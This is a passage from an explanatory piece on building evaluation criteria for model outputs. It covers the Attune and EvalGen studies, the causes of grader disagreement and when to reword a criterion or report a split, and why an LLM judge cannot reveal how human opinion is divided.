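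In tests on three datasets, Attune was more accurate than an ordinary scoring prompt. The eight experts who tried it quickly came to trust its criteria, but that trust may be misplaced, since criteria that a model derives from existing texts can miss whatever those texts leave out. Attune offers some protection by letting users score a sample themselves and tracking how well its scores match theirs. The sample can also help users notice when their own standards have changed.

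### Remove the disagreement or report it

When two graders disagree, an evaluator can reword the criterion until they agree, or keep both verdicts and report the disagreement. Johnson and colleagues instead left out the criteria that participants disagreed about most, such as whether a picture of a guide cane may show red tape. They acknowledge that this risks repeating the dominant view, and suggest that future work could help participants reach a consensus or use measures that allow more than one right answer.

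The best choice depends on why the graders disagree:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Does "sections" mean at least two? | Reword the criterion |
| Missing knowledge | One grader doesn't know that Parmesan contains rennet | Tell the graders, or ask an expert |
| A slip | One grader overlooked the satay sauce | Check again |
| Different purposes | Should a list of companies include Nike if the tweet says "#Nike"? | Find out what the list is for |
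| Different tastes or values | Is the tone friendly? | Report the split |

In the Nike example, which comes from Shankar and colleagues' study, participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model should leave Nike off the list, and another meant only that it should drop the "#". EvalGen gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the second participant. Clearer wording would have exposed this disagreement but couldn't have settled it, because both interpretations are reasonable. Nike belongs on the list if the user is counting every mention of a brand, but perhaps not if they want only what people wrote about in full sentences.

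When graders disagree about a matter of taste, rewording the criterion can raise agreement but leave a question that no longer measures what the user cares about. If graders can't agree on whether a tone is friendly, an evaluator could ask instead whether the response opens with a greeting. Graders would nearly always agree, but a cold response that starts with "Hello!" would pass.

Reporting a split has the opposite danger of making a factual question look like a matter of opinion. If six out of ten graders say a dish is free of peanuts, the evaluator should have someone read the ingredient list instead of reporting 60% support for the dish's safety.

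Evaluators often can't tell at first which kind of disagreement they are dealing with. To find out, they can ask the graders for their reasons, clarify the wording, supply any missing facts and have the graders assess new responses. New responses matter because graders who have discussed the old ones may remember what they agreed to say. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about taste or values.

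When people still disagree about a criterion, a majority verdict loses information because it treats a six-to-four vote the same as a ten-to-zero vote. The workshop participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures, and on 63% of the pictures of the board game. A developer who saw only the majority verdicts would not know that so many pictures were contested.

Measuring how people split on a criterion takes more graders than finding the majority view. If 6 out of 10 people call a response friendly, the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 90%. With 60 out of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Because this takes so many graders, it makes sense to save it for the few important criteria that people keep disagreeing about. Those criteria also fit badly into a rule that a response must pass every criterion, because the result would depend on who happened to grade it. An evaluator can score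 the other criteria as usual and report the contested ones beside them.

A split among people also limits how often a judge can agree with them. If 60% of people find a response friendly, a judge that answers "yes" will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no single verdict can do better. Running the judge 100 times won't reveal the split, because variation in its answers reflects the model's own uncertainty, and a model can answer "yes" every time to a question that divides people almost evenly. Giving the judge different personas might reveal the split, but only if each persona judges as the people it represents would.
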